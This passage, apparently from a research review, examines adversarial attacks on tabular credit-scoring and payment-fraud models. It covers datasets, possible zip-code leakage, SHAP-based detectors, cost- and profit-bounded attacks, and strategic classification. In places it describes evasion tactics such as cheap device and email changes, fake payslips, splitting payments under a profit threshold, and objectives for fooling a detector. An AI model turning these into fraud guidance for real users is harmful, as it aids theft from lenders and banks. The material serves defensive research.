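The rise in risk score means that training gave the model weights that penalize the fixed shift's combination of changes. Because the model is linear, it penalizes the same changes in honest applicants. If the original model favoured high incomes and low debt ratios, an honest borrower who improves in just those ways could now get a worse score.

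An adaptive attack would be easy to run here. The tester would compute new gradients for each trained model and let the attacker choose any change from zero up to the budget. A defaulter would count as caught only if the model flags every version tried, including the original. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring record by record in this way, and they warn that testing only with the attack used in training is likely to overestimate robustness. TabularBench already applies part of this scoring rule, since it counts a bad loan as missed if the model misses it before the attack.

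Without that test, the lowest score in each row of the table is more informative than the highest. Excluding the noise, which also alters good borrowers, the lowest score is 0.856 for ordinary training and 0.894 for FGSM training, both under DeepFool. If the DeepFool loans also came from another model, the 0.894 is probably too high.

DeepFool may also have been a weak attack. It has no limit on how much it can change an input, so it should overturn at least as many decisions as FGSM. But it did worse against the ordinary neural network, which still flagged 75.1% of defaulters under DeepFool and 69.8% under FGSM.

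### Mixed training and the Prosper loans

Mixed training gave the transformer its best score under DeepFool, 0.917, and nearly its best under noise, 0.875. It barely lowered the score on unaltered loans. Niewzwaag and colleagues therefore recommend it to lenders who don't know which attack to expect. But the study trained the mixed models on all four attacks and tested them on the same four. Training on three and testing on the fourth would have better shown how they handle an unfamiliar attack. No targeted attack brought the mixed transformer below its score of 0.903 on unaltered loans, so the test included no attack strong enough to measure its robustness.

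The noise results are weak evidence about attackers because salt-and-pepper noise is not designed to get a loan approved. It lowers the share of good borrowers that the ordinary transformer approves from 84.0% to 80.8%. An applicant would only make changes that help, so the noise is a better model of data-entry errors than of fraud.

Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender, using the borrower's state instead of the zip code. The test sets had only about 3,900 loans each. These are the neural network's ROC AUCs.

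| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.698 | 0.588 | 0.587 | 0.545 | 0.690 |
| FGSM | 0.705 | 0.811 | 0.806 | 0.767 | 0.697 |
| PGD | 0.703 | 0.827 | 0.822 | 0.766 | 0.695 |
| Mixed | 0.699 | 0.761 | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.691 |

They read this as confirmation that the pattern holds beyond Lending Club, and it does. The anomaly also recurs, with the FGSM-trained network ranking borrowers much better when defaulters attack (0.811) than when nobody does (0.705). The transformer gained less on Prosper, reaching 0.712 under FGSM after FGSM training, compared with 0.699 on unaltered loans. The replication is good evidence that models learn to recognise these attacks on a second dataset, but it adds little on whether they would resist an attacker who adapts.

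### Why are these loans so easy to predict?

A clean ROC AUC of about 0.90 is higher than other work on Lending Club reports. The models in TabularBench score between 0.71 and 0.72. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, a benchmark of 19 public credit datasets that they checked for leaked information, report 0.64 to 0.70 for two simple models on three tables labelled as Lending Club data. On Prosper, the Twente study's figure is lower than PaMIR's, at about 0.70 compared with 0.75 to 0.77. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) also describes the Lending Club task as difficult with the columns available to a lender.

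A score this high first raises the suspicion of data leakage, meaning that the model's inputs contain information about the outcome that the lender would not have had when deciding. The leak usually comes from a column filled in after the loan began, such as total payments or money recovered after default. Liashkov and colleagues show how large the effect can be in data from Bondora, a European lending platform, where 31 columns record later events. Only one of these columns reveals the outcome almost completely by itself, but the other 30 together predict it perfectly, with a ROC AUC of 1.000. The 46 columns known at the time of application give 0.768.

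Other studies of Lending Club remove such columns. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* leaves out total payments, and *The Challenger* (2025) excludes everything recorded after the loan was issued. Niewzwaag and colleagues report dropping only the issue date as leakage. However, none of the columns they name records payments or recoveries, so this common form of leakage is not an obvious explanation.

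They also keep the interest rate and the credit grade, which *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018) classes as leaky data. Lending Club sets both before it issues the loan, so they reflect the lender's judgement of risk, not the outcome. *P2P Loan acceptance and default prediction with Artificial Intelligence* (2019) leaves them out to predict default without relying on that judgement. The two features can't account for the 0.90, because LCLD includes them too and models trained on it reach only 0.72.

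The remaining feature is zip code, which Niewzwaag and colleagues keep as a one-hot category. A real zip code should be only weakly related to whether one person repays. But many people handle public versions of loan data, and a column that someone has rebuilt or anonymised can end up correlated with the outcome. Such a column could raise the ROC AUC without revealing the outcome of every loan. If certain zip codes perfectly identified two thirds of the defaulters, and the model ranked the other third with a ROC AUC of 0.70, the overall ROC AUC would be 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.70 = 0.90.

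The noise results fit this suspicion. Noise is the only attack that changes zip codes, and it lowers the ordinary transformer's ROC AUC on Lending Club from 0.905 to 0.864. On Prosper, where noise swaps states instead, the ROC AUC falls from 0.711 to 0.708. A leak in the zip codes would explain this difference, and also why training on FGSM, which never changes zip codes, gives no protection against noise. But the two datasets differ in other ways, and the paper contains no default rates by zip code, so the leak remains unproven.

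Anyone with the data could settle the matter by tabulating those rates or retraining without the column. PaMIR's automatic check for this type of leak flags a category that covers at least 30 loans, has a default rate of 90% or more, and contains at least half of all defaults. A full table would be safer, because if several zip codes leak, each could contain less than half of the defaults and go unflagged.

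If zip code does leak, the study understates the damage attacks can do, because a model that relies on a column FGSM cannot change will look resistant to FGSM. FGSM lowered the neural network's ROC AUC by 0.11 on Prosper but only 0.03 on Lending Club.

### Defences that look for manipulation

Detecting altered applications can itself be a defence, if the lender does it openly and tests the detector against people who try to evade it. Straus, Andreev and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining to defend*, built such a system for peer-to-peer loans. It has an ordinary neural network, an adversarially trained one, and a switch that selects which of the two scores each application.

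The switch uses SHAP values, which divide a model's score among the columns. In a linear model whose columns are independent, a column's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. For example, if income has a weight of −0.8 and an average of 0.2, an income of 0.3 contributes −0.08 to the risk score. If FGSM raises that income to 0.4, the contribution doubles to −0.16. An attack targets the columns that matter most to the model, so it may leave an unusual pattern in the SHAP values even when each input value looks normal. The switch sends applications with a suspicious pattern to the robust network and the rest to the ordinary one.

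Compared with adversarial training alone, the switch raised ROC AUC on unaltered loans by 0.0541 and left performance under attack the same. A false alarm does little harm, because the applicant still gets a score rather than a refusal. But the gain depends on how much adversarial training lowers ROC AUC on unaltered loans. In the 2026 Twente study, which shares an author with this one, no type of adversarial training lowered it by more than 0.006 on Lending Club, so a switch could have recovered almost nothing.

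Straus and colleagues mention no adaptive attack in their abstract. Equal performance under attack suggests that the switch caught nearly all the altered applications. That is less impressive if they carried a shift as regular as the one in the later study. An attacker who knew about the switch would search for a change that lowers the ordinary network's risk score and also keeps the SHAP pattern normal:

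maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) − c · D(x + δ),

where D is the detector's suspicion score and c sets how much weight to give it. For an applicant just above the refusal threshold, a change much smaller than 0.1 might be enough, and it would disturb the SHAP values less. The attacker could instead accept detection and try to fool the robust network.

Carlini and colleagues treat this kind of test as the minimum for any claim of robustness. A defence works only if no permitted attack succeeds, and nobody can try them all, so failed attacks count as evidence only when the tester has made a serious effort to break that particular defence. In their view, a test with standard attacks is "of very limited utility", because those attacks were tuned against older defences. They also reject assuming that the attacker doesn't know the defence exists. This is a strict standard for a lender, whose applicants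 cannot see the model, but secrecy is unreliable because employees leave and software vendors sell to several firms.

The history of published defences supports them. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examines a defence called Sabre and shows that correcting a single line of its code breaks it. The original evaluation had no adaptive attack. Sabre also appeared more accurate under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM, which was a warning sign because the longer attack should do at least as much damage.

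Using SHAP values to detect attacks is an older idea. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, computed SHAP values inside image networks and trained a second network to separate normal images from attacked ones. The second network detected attacks accurately, including some made by methods absent from its training data. This is useful evidence that detection can transfer to new attack methods, but those attacks targeted the classifier, not the detector.

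In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Fraud Detection in Financial Systems*, Kapdi (2026) ran ten attacks on payment-fraud models trained on IEEE-CIS, including XGBoost and a transformer, and reports that performance collapsed. Kapdi recovered some of the lost performance with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a model for scoring an original record and its altered version differently. Kapdi also built a classifier that identifies the type of attack, which could help an investigator, but an attacker who adapts has no reason to use one of the ten known types. Neither the project's abstract nor that of Straus and colleagues describes an adaptive attack.

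Before treating a failed attack as evidence that a model is robust, a tester can check whether the attack is strong enough. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a near-copy of the defended model with a known weakness, planted within the limits on what the attack may change. For a loan model, the tester might make the copy approve one altered version of an application that it would otherwise refuse. If the attack cannot find that version, its failure against the real model is little evidence of robustness.

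Schwab and Kriebel (2026) attacked credit models that read the borrower's own description of the loan, and found that small wording changes that preserved the meaning could substantially alter the models' output. They evaluated adversarial training and topic modelling as defences. Topic modelling represents a description by the subjects it covers, so the lender doesn't need to detect rewording as long as the new words suggest the same subjects.

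## Attackers with budgets and profits in payment fraud and home lending

The tests so far limit an attacker by the distance between the original record and the altered one. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) limits the attacker by money instead. It puts a price on every change to a record, and one version of the test also counts what a successful fraud earns. The simulated attacker fooled an undefended neural network for detecting payment fraud almost every time, at an average profit of $125.

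### Why price a change instead of measuring it?

For a fraudulent $200 payment from an Android phone, the data provide no way to decide whether raising the amount to $201 is imperceptible, or at what amount the change would become perceptible. A switch from Android to iPhone has no natural size. Kireev and colleagues add that imperceptibility may not matter even if someone could define it. Raising the payment to $2,000 is an obvious change, but a thief will make it if the payment goes through. The bank can better judge whether anyone would attempt a change by how much it would cost the attacker.

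Their cost-bounded attacker has a budget of ε dollars and looks for a valid record x′ that the model F gets wrong:

F(x′) ≠ y, subject to c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here c(x, x′) is the total cost of changing x into x′, summed across columns. Changes to categories can have a cost as well as changes to numbers, and raising a number can cost more than lowering it. Much of the work on decision trees limits each column separately, so it doesn't account for the total cost of changing several.

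A fixed budget still treats a $20 fraud and a $2,000 fraud alike. The utility-bounded attacker compares the price with the gain g, such as the payment amount, and goes ahead only if the profit reaches a margin τ:

g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ.

If the attacker cannot change the gain g(x) from a record, requiring a profit of at least τ is the same as giving each record its own budget, ε(x) = g(x) − τ. For example, if getting past the model costs $50 and the attacker accepts any profit above zero, an attack is worthwhile only when the gain exceeds $50.

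| Gain | Profit after spending $50 | Most the attacker would spend | Effect of training every record against $50 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$30 | $20 | Covers attacks that nobody would pay for |
| $200 | $150 | $200 | Leaves attacks costing $50 to $200 |
| $2,000 | $1,950 | $2,000 | Leaves attacks costing $50 to $2,000 |

The uniform defence is wasted on the $20 payment, and it makes small payments harder to classify because the model has to rely less on columns that would have helped. The defence is also far too weak for the $2,000 payment. If it raises the cost of getting through from $50 to $60, the thief still makes $1,940.

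### The greedy search

Kireev and colleagues treat the attack as a walk through a graph. Each point in the graph is a valid record, and a line joins two records that differ in one column. The price of that change is the length of the line. From the current record, the attack scores each affordable next step by

(fall in the fraud score) ÷ (price of the change),

takes the best one, and repeats until the model's decision changes or no affordable step remains.

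Suppose a payment has a fraud score of 0.60 and the model blocks anything above 0.50. A new device type costs $0.10 and lowers the score by 0.05. A new email domain costs $0.20 and lowers it by 0.08. A different card costs $20 and lowers it by 0.30. The device lowers the score most per dollar, followed by the email, so the attack changes those two and gets through at 0.47 for $0.30. If the score had started at 0.75, the attack would have made all three changes for $20.30, although changing the card alone would have been enough.

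The search needs only the model's score, so it works on boosted trees as well as neural networks. Kireev and colleagues compared this greedy search with an exhaustive one that always finds the cheapest evasion. The median difference in cost was zero. On average, the greedy attack cost 1.8 times the minimum, or 1.03 times against the neural network, but a few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum. Trees could produce such cases when changing either the device or the email alone doesn't move the score but changing both would. The greedy search would then pass over both changes and select the $20 card.

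Even with 1,000 steps, a version of PGD adapted to work with prices succeeded less often than the greedy attack, and its successful attacks cost more.

### Training against a priced attack

Kireev and colleagues' greedy attack takes 1 to 10 seconds per record. Even at one second per record, a single pass of adversarial training over 100,000 records would take more than a day. For training, they therefore replace the graph with a continuous region that PGD can search quickly.

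Take a card that is either Visa, encoded (1, 0), or Mastercard, encoded (0, 1), with a switch costing $20. The relaxed version also allows points in between, and charges for them in proportion. The point (0.5, 0.5) costs $10. It isn't a card, but PGD can pass through it. For a whole record, the relaxed price is

the sum over categories of pᵢ · ½‖Δᵢ‖₁ + the sum over numbers of qⱼ · |Δⱼ|,

where Δ is the change in a column, ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes within a one-hot block, pᵢ is the price of the cheapest switch, and qⱼ is the price per unit, which can differ for increases and decreases. All points within the budget form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside. That makes it easy to find the nearest allowed point whenever a PGD step goes too far.

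The price of changing a feature is not always proportional to the size of the change. In the extended version of the paper, Kireev and colleagues model credit piggybacking, in which someone with a good credit history lets a buyer share it for a fee. They assume that each purchase costs $10,000 and moves the buyer's score halfway to the maximum of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95. Replacing the score s with log₂(1 − s) makes each purchase a step of equal length, so the same method applies.

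The relaxed price never exceeds the real one, so the region contains every real attack within the budget, but it also contains records that could not exist. With a device price of $0.10 and a budget of $10, for example, the formula allows a device block to move 100 times as far as a real device switch would move it. Requiring the network to withstand these impossible records can reduce its accuracy.

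### Payments

On IEEE-CIS, the simulated thief could change only the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20, a price taken from US-based darknet markets. The thief's gain was the payment amount. Without a defence, XGBoost classified 83% of the test payments correctly, the neural network TabNet 77% and logistic regression 62%.

These accuracies come from balanced data, since random guessing scored 50%, but Zeng and colleagues report that 3.5% of IEEE-CIS payments are fraudulent. If fraud were that rare and TabNet had the same error rate on fraudulent and honest payments, only about 11% of the payments it flagged would be fraudulent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how useful such a model would be in service.

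The cost-bounded attack fooled TabNet on close to 100% of the payments it had classified correctly. The attacker's average profit ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. The attack's success rate was at least 50 percentage points lower against logistic regression than against TabNet, but mostly because logistic regression made little use of the data. No attack in the test could affect a model with the three columns attackers could change blanked out, and that model was 68.5% accurate, well above logistic regression.

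One set of results is inconsistent. All three changes together cost $20.30, so a $30 budget and an unlimited budget allow the same attacks. Yet averaged over the three models, the greedy attack succeeded on 56.6% of payments with $30 and 68.2% with no limit. Versions that kept 10 or 100 candidates at each step succeeded on about 56% with either budget. Kireev and colleagues describe the success rates as equal for all three versions, which is true only for the limited budgets. The success rates at $30 may be too low.

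The table shows how each defence changed TabNet's accuracy on unaltered records. A lower required profit makes a defence stricter because the attacker used in training can spend more.

| Dataset | Defence | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | None | 77% |
| IEEE-CIS | Uniform budget | $1: 73%; $3: 72%; $10: 69%; $30: 66% |
| IEEE-CIS | Required profit | $500: 75%; $200: 73%; $100: 70%; $50: 69%; $20: 69%; $10: 66%; $0: 68% |
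| IEEE-CIS | Changeable columns blanked | 68.5% |
| HomeCredit | None | 68% |
| HomeCredit | Uniform budget | $10: 68%; $100: 67%; $300: 67%; $1,000: 67%; $4,000: 63% |
| HomeCredit | Required profit | $1m: 68%; $800,000: 66%; $600,000: 61%; $400,000: 60%; $300,000: 57% |
| HomeCredit | Changeable columns blanked | 55.6% |

Both defences worked against the attacker they were built for. After uniform training, attackers made substantial profits only if they spent more than the training budget. After training with a required profit, attackers on IEEE-CIS succeeded only if they accepted a smaller profit than the one used in training. On HomeCredit their success and profit also fell, but networks trained with a required profit below $500,000 did not completely stop attackers who wanted more than the training figure. The tests use a greedy search, which needs no gradients and differs from the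 PGD attack used in training, so they are stronger evidence than FraudBench's or the Twente study's.

The strictest defences on payments were not worth using, though. As Kireev and colleagues point out, uniform training at $30 left TabNet less accurate than blanking the three columns, which gives complete protection by itself. The same applies to training with a required profit of $10 or $0.

The oversized region is a likely cause. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) required the numbers in each relaxed category block to be non-negative and sum to 1, as they do in a real one. They also priced email domains individually, so a model can safely keep using those that no thief would pay for. A Yahoo address cost $0.12 from an online shop, an EarthLink address cost $50 because it requires an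 internet subscription, and some old domains were impossible to get.

They tested the greedy attack against TabNet on three balanced datasets: IEEE-CIS, BAF (bank credit applications) and a set of simulated card payments.

| Dataset and budget | No attack, ordinary | No attack, defended | Attack, ordinary | Attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | 79.0% | 74.9% | 40.1% | 72.6% |
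| BAF, $1 | 75.5% | 70.9% | 48.3% | 70.4% |
| Simulated cards, $100 | 83.1% | 72.8% | 70.6% | 72.6% |

On IEEE-CIS, the defence lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.1 points and raised accuracy under attack by 32.5. If all errors count equally, it reduces total errors once more than about 11% of potential attackers attack. On the simulated card payments, it lowered ordinary accuracy by 10.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 2.0, so the threshold is about 84%. In that simulation, a thief could change the city of a purchase only by travelling there, at $0.10 per kilometre, and the undefended network was already fairly robust.

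### Home loans

HomeCredit contains about 300,000 loan applications, and the task is to predict which applicants will default. Kireev and colleagues used 33 columns and let the attacker change 28 of them. They counted the entire loan as the attacker's gain. Changing the hour or weekday of the application cost $0.10 each, and changing the phone number cost $10. Changes to official documents, such as a temporary transfer of car ownership, cost $100, and changing education or family status cost $1,000. Each extra dollar of stated income cost $1.

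Kireev and colleagues left out logistic regression because it did no better than guessing. XGBoost was 65% accurate and TabNet 68%. Attacks on these two models succeeded roughly 80% to 100% of the time across budgets from $1 to $10,000, with average profits of $400,000 to $600,000. A $1 budget covers little more than the five cheapest changes, so many decisions must have depended on details such as the time of application.

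These costs are too small to deter most attackers seeking a profit. Altering every changeable column on the list except income and outside credit scores costs $4,340.50 in total, less than 1% of a $500,000 loan. Counting the full loan as the gain also favours the attacker. That is right for someone who plans to disappear with all the money, but a borrower who pays several instalments before defaulting keeps less.

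### Can a uniform defence help the attacker?

On HomeCredit, uniform training did little against profit-seeking attackers, and at $4,000 it raised their average profit above what they made from the undefended network. Kireev and colleagues conclude that a defence with a single budget can make matters worse. On IEEE-CIS, uniform training did help against profit-seeking attackers.

The prices explain much of the contrast. On IEEE-CIS, $30 covers every possible change, so a larger budget gives an attacker nothing more, even on a $2,000 payment. On HomeCredit, the largest uniform budget was $4,000, while an attacker seeking a $500,000 loan could spend a hundred times as much. On the largest loans, the defences based on required profit therefore trained against attackers with much larger budgets. The experiment changed both the size of the budget and how it was distributed, and it did not include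 a uniform budget of, say, $100,000.

The increase in profit at $4,000 may occur because a $4,000 attacker cannot afford one full piggybacking purchase at $10,000, so training against that attacker pushes the network to rely on credit scores. An attacker who expects to make $500,000 can buy several of these purchases.

The average profits that Kireev and colleagues report probably count failed attacks as zero, in which case a higher average does mean more money per loan attacked. The paper defines profit as an average over successful attacks only, but attackers on HomeCredit who demanded margins of up to $800,000 averaged only $200,000 to $400,000, which is impossible under that definition. The difference matters because an average over successful attacks alone can rise when a defence improves. If attacks on loans of $100,000, $200,000 and $900,000 all succeed, the average gain is $400,000.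 If a defence stops the two smaller ones, the average becomes $900,000, although the attacker takes less in total.

Even so, the average leaves out bad loans that the model approves from unaltered applications, and a less accurate model approves more of them. A lender would want to know its total loss. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) comes closer to this by measuring attacks by the lender's expected loss instead of the attacker's profit.

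A comparison at equal accuracy gives better support for tailored budgets. On both datasets, profit-seekers earned less from networks trained with a required profit than from uniformly trained networks of the same accuracy. On HomeCredit, training with a required profit of $1 million cut attack success by 40% with no loss of accuracy. Against attackers with a fixed budget, neither method was consistently better. Training with a required profit therefore looks like the better choice for a lender that doesn't know what its attackers want. The claim that uniform training backfires is based on one setting with one network.

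### How much do the prices have to be right?

Kireev and colleagues name the reliance on assumed costs, budgets and gains as the main limitation of their work, but they argue that the defender needs only a lower bound on prices. If a model withstands every attack that would cost up to $10 at the assumed prices, and the real prices are at least as high, it also withstands every attack that really costs up to $10.

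The logic is sound, but the bound has to hold for every change, and their own later work shows how easily it fails. In the HomeCredit test, adding $20,000 to a stated income was assumed to cost $20,000. For BAF, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues priced the same lie at $10, the cost of a fake payslip. The flat price of $0.20 for an email address was also too high, because a Yahoo account cost $0.12. Reuse lowers prices further. A thief who pays $20 for a card and uses it ten times spends $2 per payment.

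A single mistake of this kind can undo a defence. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) found that the cheapest manipulation still available determined a phishing detector's robustness, across all the models and price lists tested. Raising prices helped only when it removed the cheap manipulations. In payment fraud, for example, if an attacker could get a payment through by changing device for $0.10, raising the price of a stolen card from $20 to $200 would make no difference.

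A defender can be cautious by assuming very low prices for changing each column, but the model must then withstand a wider range of changes. If the assumed price is zero, the model cannot safely use the column at all, and on IEEE-CIS that meant an accuracy of 68.5%. Better price estimates therefore improve both accuracy and safety, which is a reason to ask fraud analysts for them, as researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai did for card payments. For defences based on profit, the bank also needs an upper bound on the attacker's gain.

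Kireev and colleagues also treated the changeable columns as independent, and say they avoided linked ones. Yet the HomeCredit list includes three columns that each record whether two of an applicant's registered, home and work addresses are in different regions. If the registered address is in the same region as the other two, the home and work addresses must also be in the same region as each other. An attack that sets the three columns separately can produce an impossible applicant. It can also overstate the attacker's cost, because one false address might change two of the columns for a single $100. The reported success rates could therefore be too high or too low. The attack that Ben-Tov and colleagues later built handles linked columns, but it does not measure the cost of changes in dollars.

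The main experiments held the gain constant. In an appendix, Kireev and colleagues let the thief change the payment amount on IEEE-CIS. Every defended network still did better than the undefended one, but stricter defences no longer reliably made the model safer. Some networks trained with a high required profit resisted attacks better than those trained with a low one. The test was also easy on the defences, because raising a payment by $1 cost the thief $1 and so brought no extra profit. With a stolen card, however, charging $400 may cost the thief no more than charging $200.

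A thief can also get around a fixed required profit by splitting a payment. A network trained with a required profit of $500 gets no adversarial training on payments below $500. A thief who wants $2,000 can therefore make five payments of $400, and at these prices almost all of the money is profit. To prevent this, a bank would have to set the required profit per thief or per card rather than per payment.

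Finally, the attacker's queries are free, though the greedy attack may score thousands of versions of a record. In practice, a thief can lose the card when a payment is declined. If each try carried a 1% chance of losing a $20 card, it would cost $0.20 on average, and 1,000 tries would cost $200, more than the $125 profit against TabNet. Kireev and colleagues note that a tester could subtract the risk of detection from the gain, but they don't do so in their experiments. The profits are therefore closer to what a thief with a good copy of the model could earn.

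### Gaming and improvement

Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem called strategic classification. A lender chooses and announces a rule, expecting applicants who know it to change their data whenever approval is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. Applicants make the same calculation as a utility-bounded attacker, except that the outcome is usually just approval or refusal, with no dollar amount. Unlike the attacker model, strategic classification also covers honest, creditworthy applicants who respond to the rule.

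Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld connect the two fields in *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024). Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model for an opponent who gains from any error. On a standard set of small photographs, it reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 93.1% to 79.8%. The paper's method instead trains the model against a chosen set of goals that the opponent might have. This reduces accuracy less if the set includes the real goal, but a wrong guess leaves the model exposed, much as a wrong price does.

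Defending against every response can also harm reliable borrowers. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses 301,536 FICO scores, the credit scores common in the United States, rescaled from 0 to 100. Lenders typically require about 58 for their best rates. Suppose applicants can gain six points by opening extra accounts, and a lender raises the bar to 64 to compensate. A reliable borrower with a score of 60 now has to open extra accounts too or pay a higher rate.

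Some borrowers respond to a lending model by becoming better credit risks, and they deserve a better decision. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines gaming as a change that alters the prediction but not the true outcome, and improvement as one that alters both. Suppose someone owes $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit. Moving $2,000 of the debt to another card lowers the first card's balance but leaves the total debt the same. Paying off $2,000 lowers the balance by the same amount and may make default less likely. A model that uses data only from the first card receives the same row in both cases.

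A lender that treats every such change as gaming will be too strict with people who really have improved. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) therefore looks for rules that approve as many qualified applicants as possible while keeping wrong approvals low. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that applicants whose values improve become as likely to repay as people who had those values in the original data. That may be reasonable for someone who pays off a debt, but it is wrong for someone who buys a fake payslip.

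HomeCredit's prices include $1,000 for a change in education, the assumed price of a fake diploma. A network trained to resist this forgery gives education less weight, so applicants with real degrees benefit less from them. Checking diplomas would stop the forgery and let the lender keep using the education column.

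## The Feedzai study of card fraud and features computed from past transactions

Kireev and colleagues let a thief change only three columns of a payment. In a production system, much of the row summarises earlier payments, so one change can alter many columns. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, accounted for these knock-on changes in adversarial training at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. They used boosted trees and data from a real payment network. Their training prevented a performance loss of about 30% under moderate attacks, but reduced performance by 4% to 7% when nobody attacked.

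### One payment, many columns

Raw fields record details of a single payment, such as its amount, time, card and location. A fraudster can influence most of them. The payment company computes engineered features from the raw fields, and the model uses both. Some engineered features need only one row, such as a country taken from a phone number. Others, which Melo and colleagues call profiles, summarise many rows, such as the number of payments a card made in the last 24 hours. Further features are computed from the profiles, such as how many standard deviations a payment is above the card's average. If a card's earlier payments that week averaged $40 with a standard deviation of $20, a $100 payment is three standard deviations above the average.

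An attack that edits these features directly can produce values that no real payment history could. Suppose a card made five payments in the last 24 hours and nine in the last seven days. If the attack raises the 24-hour count to 12 and leaves the weekly count at nine, no sequence of payments matches the row, because every payment in the last 24 hours also falls within the last seven days. To reach 12 with real payments, the thief would have to make seven more within the 24-hour window. Each would change other totals for the card and the merchants, and the model would score each one too. The thief also cannot undo past payments, so the only ways to lower the count are to wait or use another card.

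Published attacks often ignore this. In an example from *Foe for Fraud* (2025), the attack shifts each anonymised column of a card payment by about 2.2 and barely changes the time and amount. The example does not identify a payment that would produce those values.

Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, avoided the problem by starting from the raw fields. Their simulated attacker has a month of the victim's bank transfers, perhaps stolen with malware. The attacker picks an amount and a time, computes the resulting features, and makes the transfer only if a substitute fraud model would let it through. An attacker with no knowledge of the bank's model got 60% to 63% of transfers past a random forest and 98% to 100% past logistic regression. But when the attacker aimed for 20 transfers per victim, the random forest caught at least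 one for 93% of victims. The bank's data contained no frauds, so the researchers trained the detectors on synthetic ones.

### Carrying a change through to the features

Melo and colleagues also change the raw fields first and then update the features in a fixed order. They change categories and locations, then shift the time of the payment, then change its amount, and finally reset the card's profiles if the thief has switched to a new card.

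Some features can be updated exactly. If a card's total for the past hour is 1,200 and the current payment falls from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,200 − 100 + 50 = 1,150. Ratios and standardised amounts can then be recalculated from the new values. A new card resets the counts, so the number of payments in the last 24 hours goes back to 1.

Shifting a payment's time is harder, because different past payments then fall inside each window. Recomputing every profile for every time the attack tries would be too slow, so Melo and colleagues estimate the new values in two ways. One payment barely changes a profile built from many, such as a large shop's monthly count, so for these they use a look-up table of the profile's average value in each hour. If the attack moves a payment from 14:00 to 20:00, the estimate is the shop's average for the later hour.

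For profiles with few payments, such as those of a single card, the researchers shifted payments forwards or backwards by between one minute and one week and computed the true profiles each time. They then trained regression models to predict those profiles from the original row and the length of the shift. Some profiles were hard to predict, so the researchers dropped them from the fraud model, with no significant loss of performance.

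The estimates make the search practical but weaken the guarantee that an altered record is valid. A regression model can predict impossible values, such as 3.4 payments in an hour or more payments in a day than in a week. Melo and colleagues report how accurately the models predict, but not how many successful attacks would still succeed after an exact recalculation of the features. The pipeline also updates only the attacked payment, although a smaller payment would also lower the card's totals the next time the thief uses the card.

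### Pricing the attacker's effort

The perturbation budget applies to the raw fields, since those are what a fraudster has to change. Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts about how hard each change is compared with the others, and set difficulty scores that add up to 100 when the attacker makes every change in full.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
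| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card with the same attributes (reset) | 33 |
| New card with different attributes (switch) | 49 |

With a budget of 30, the attacker can disguise the connection and adjust the amount but cannot change cards. A budget of 65 lets the attacker use a new card. At 100, the attacker can replace the card, location, amount and time all at once, which leaves little of the original payment.

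The cost of changing the time or amount grows with the logarithm of the change. For a shift of t milliseconds, the cost is proportional to log(t + 1). If a week's delay costs 18 points, a one-minute delay costs about 9.8, although a thief loses almost nothing by waiting a minute. The researchers describe their values as well motivated but illustrative. Kireev and colleagues used dollar prices for their profit-seeking attackers, but these costs are in points, so they cannot be used to work out whether an attack would be profitable.

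### The data and the measure

The data are proprietary and come from a payment network. Melo and colleagues kept every card with at least one fraud and 5% of the cards without any, which gave about 180 million transactions. They then kept only the card-not-present payments, mostly online purchases, where fraud is more common. This left about 34 million payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. Each payment had about 250 engineered features designed for a production system. They trained on the first 10 weeks, validated on the next four and tested on the last six. A split by time is closer to real use than a random one, because a deployed model always scores payments made after its training data.

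The sampling inflates the fraud rate. If nearly all legitimate payments came from cards without fraud, the true rate among card-not-present payments would be about 0.06%.

The model is LightGBM, and the main measure is partial AUC. A ROC curve shows a model's recall at each false-positive rate, the share of honest payments it wrongly flags. The full area includes thresholds that no payment company would use. On 34 million payments, a false-positive rate of 10% would mean more than three million false alarms. Melo and colleagues therefore measure only the part of the curve up to a rate of 1%:

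partial AUC = (1 / 0.01) × the area under the ROC curve between false-positive rates of 0 and 0.01.

Dividing by 0.01 turns the area into an average recall over that range. Random ranking scores 0.005 and a perfect model scores 1. The undefended model scored 0.42. At a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, it caught 58% of fraud. At that threshold, about 41% of the payments it flagged would be fraudulent in this sample, but about 3% would be if the true fraud rate were 0.06%.

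### Adversarial training for boosted trees

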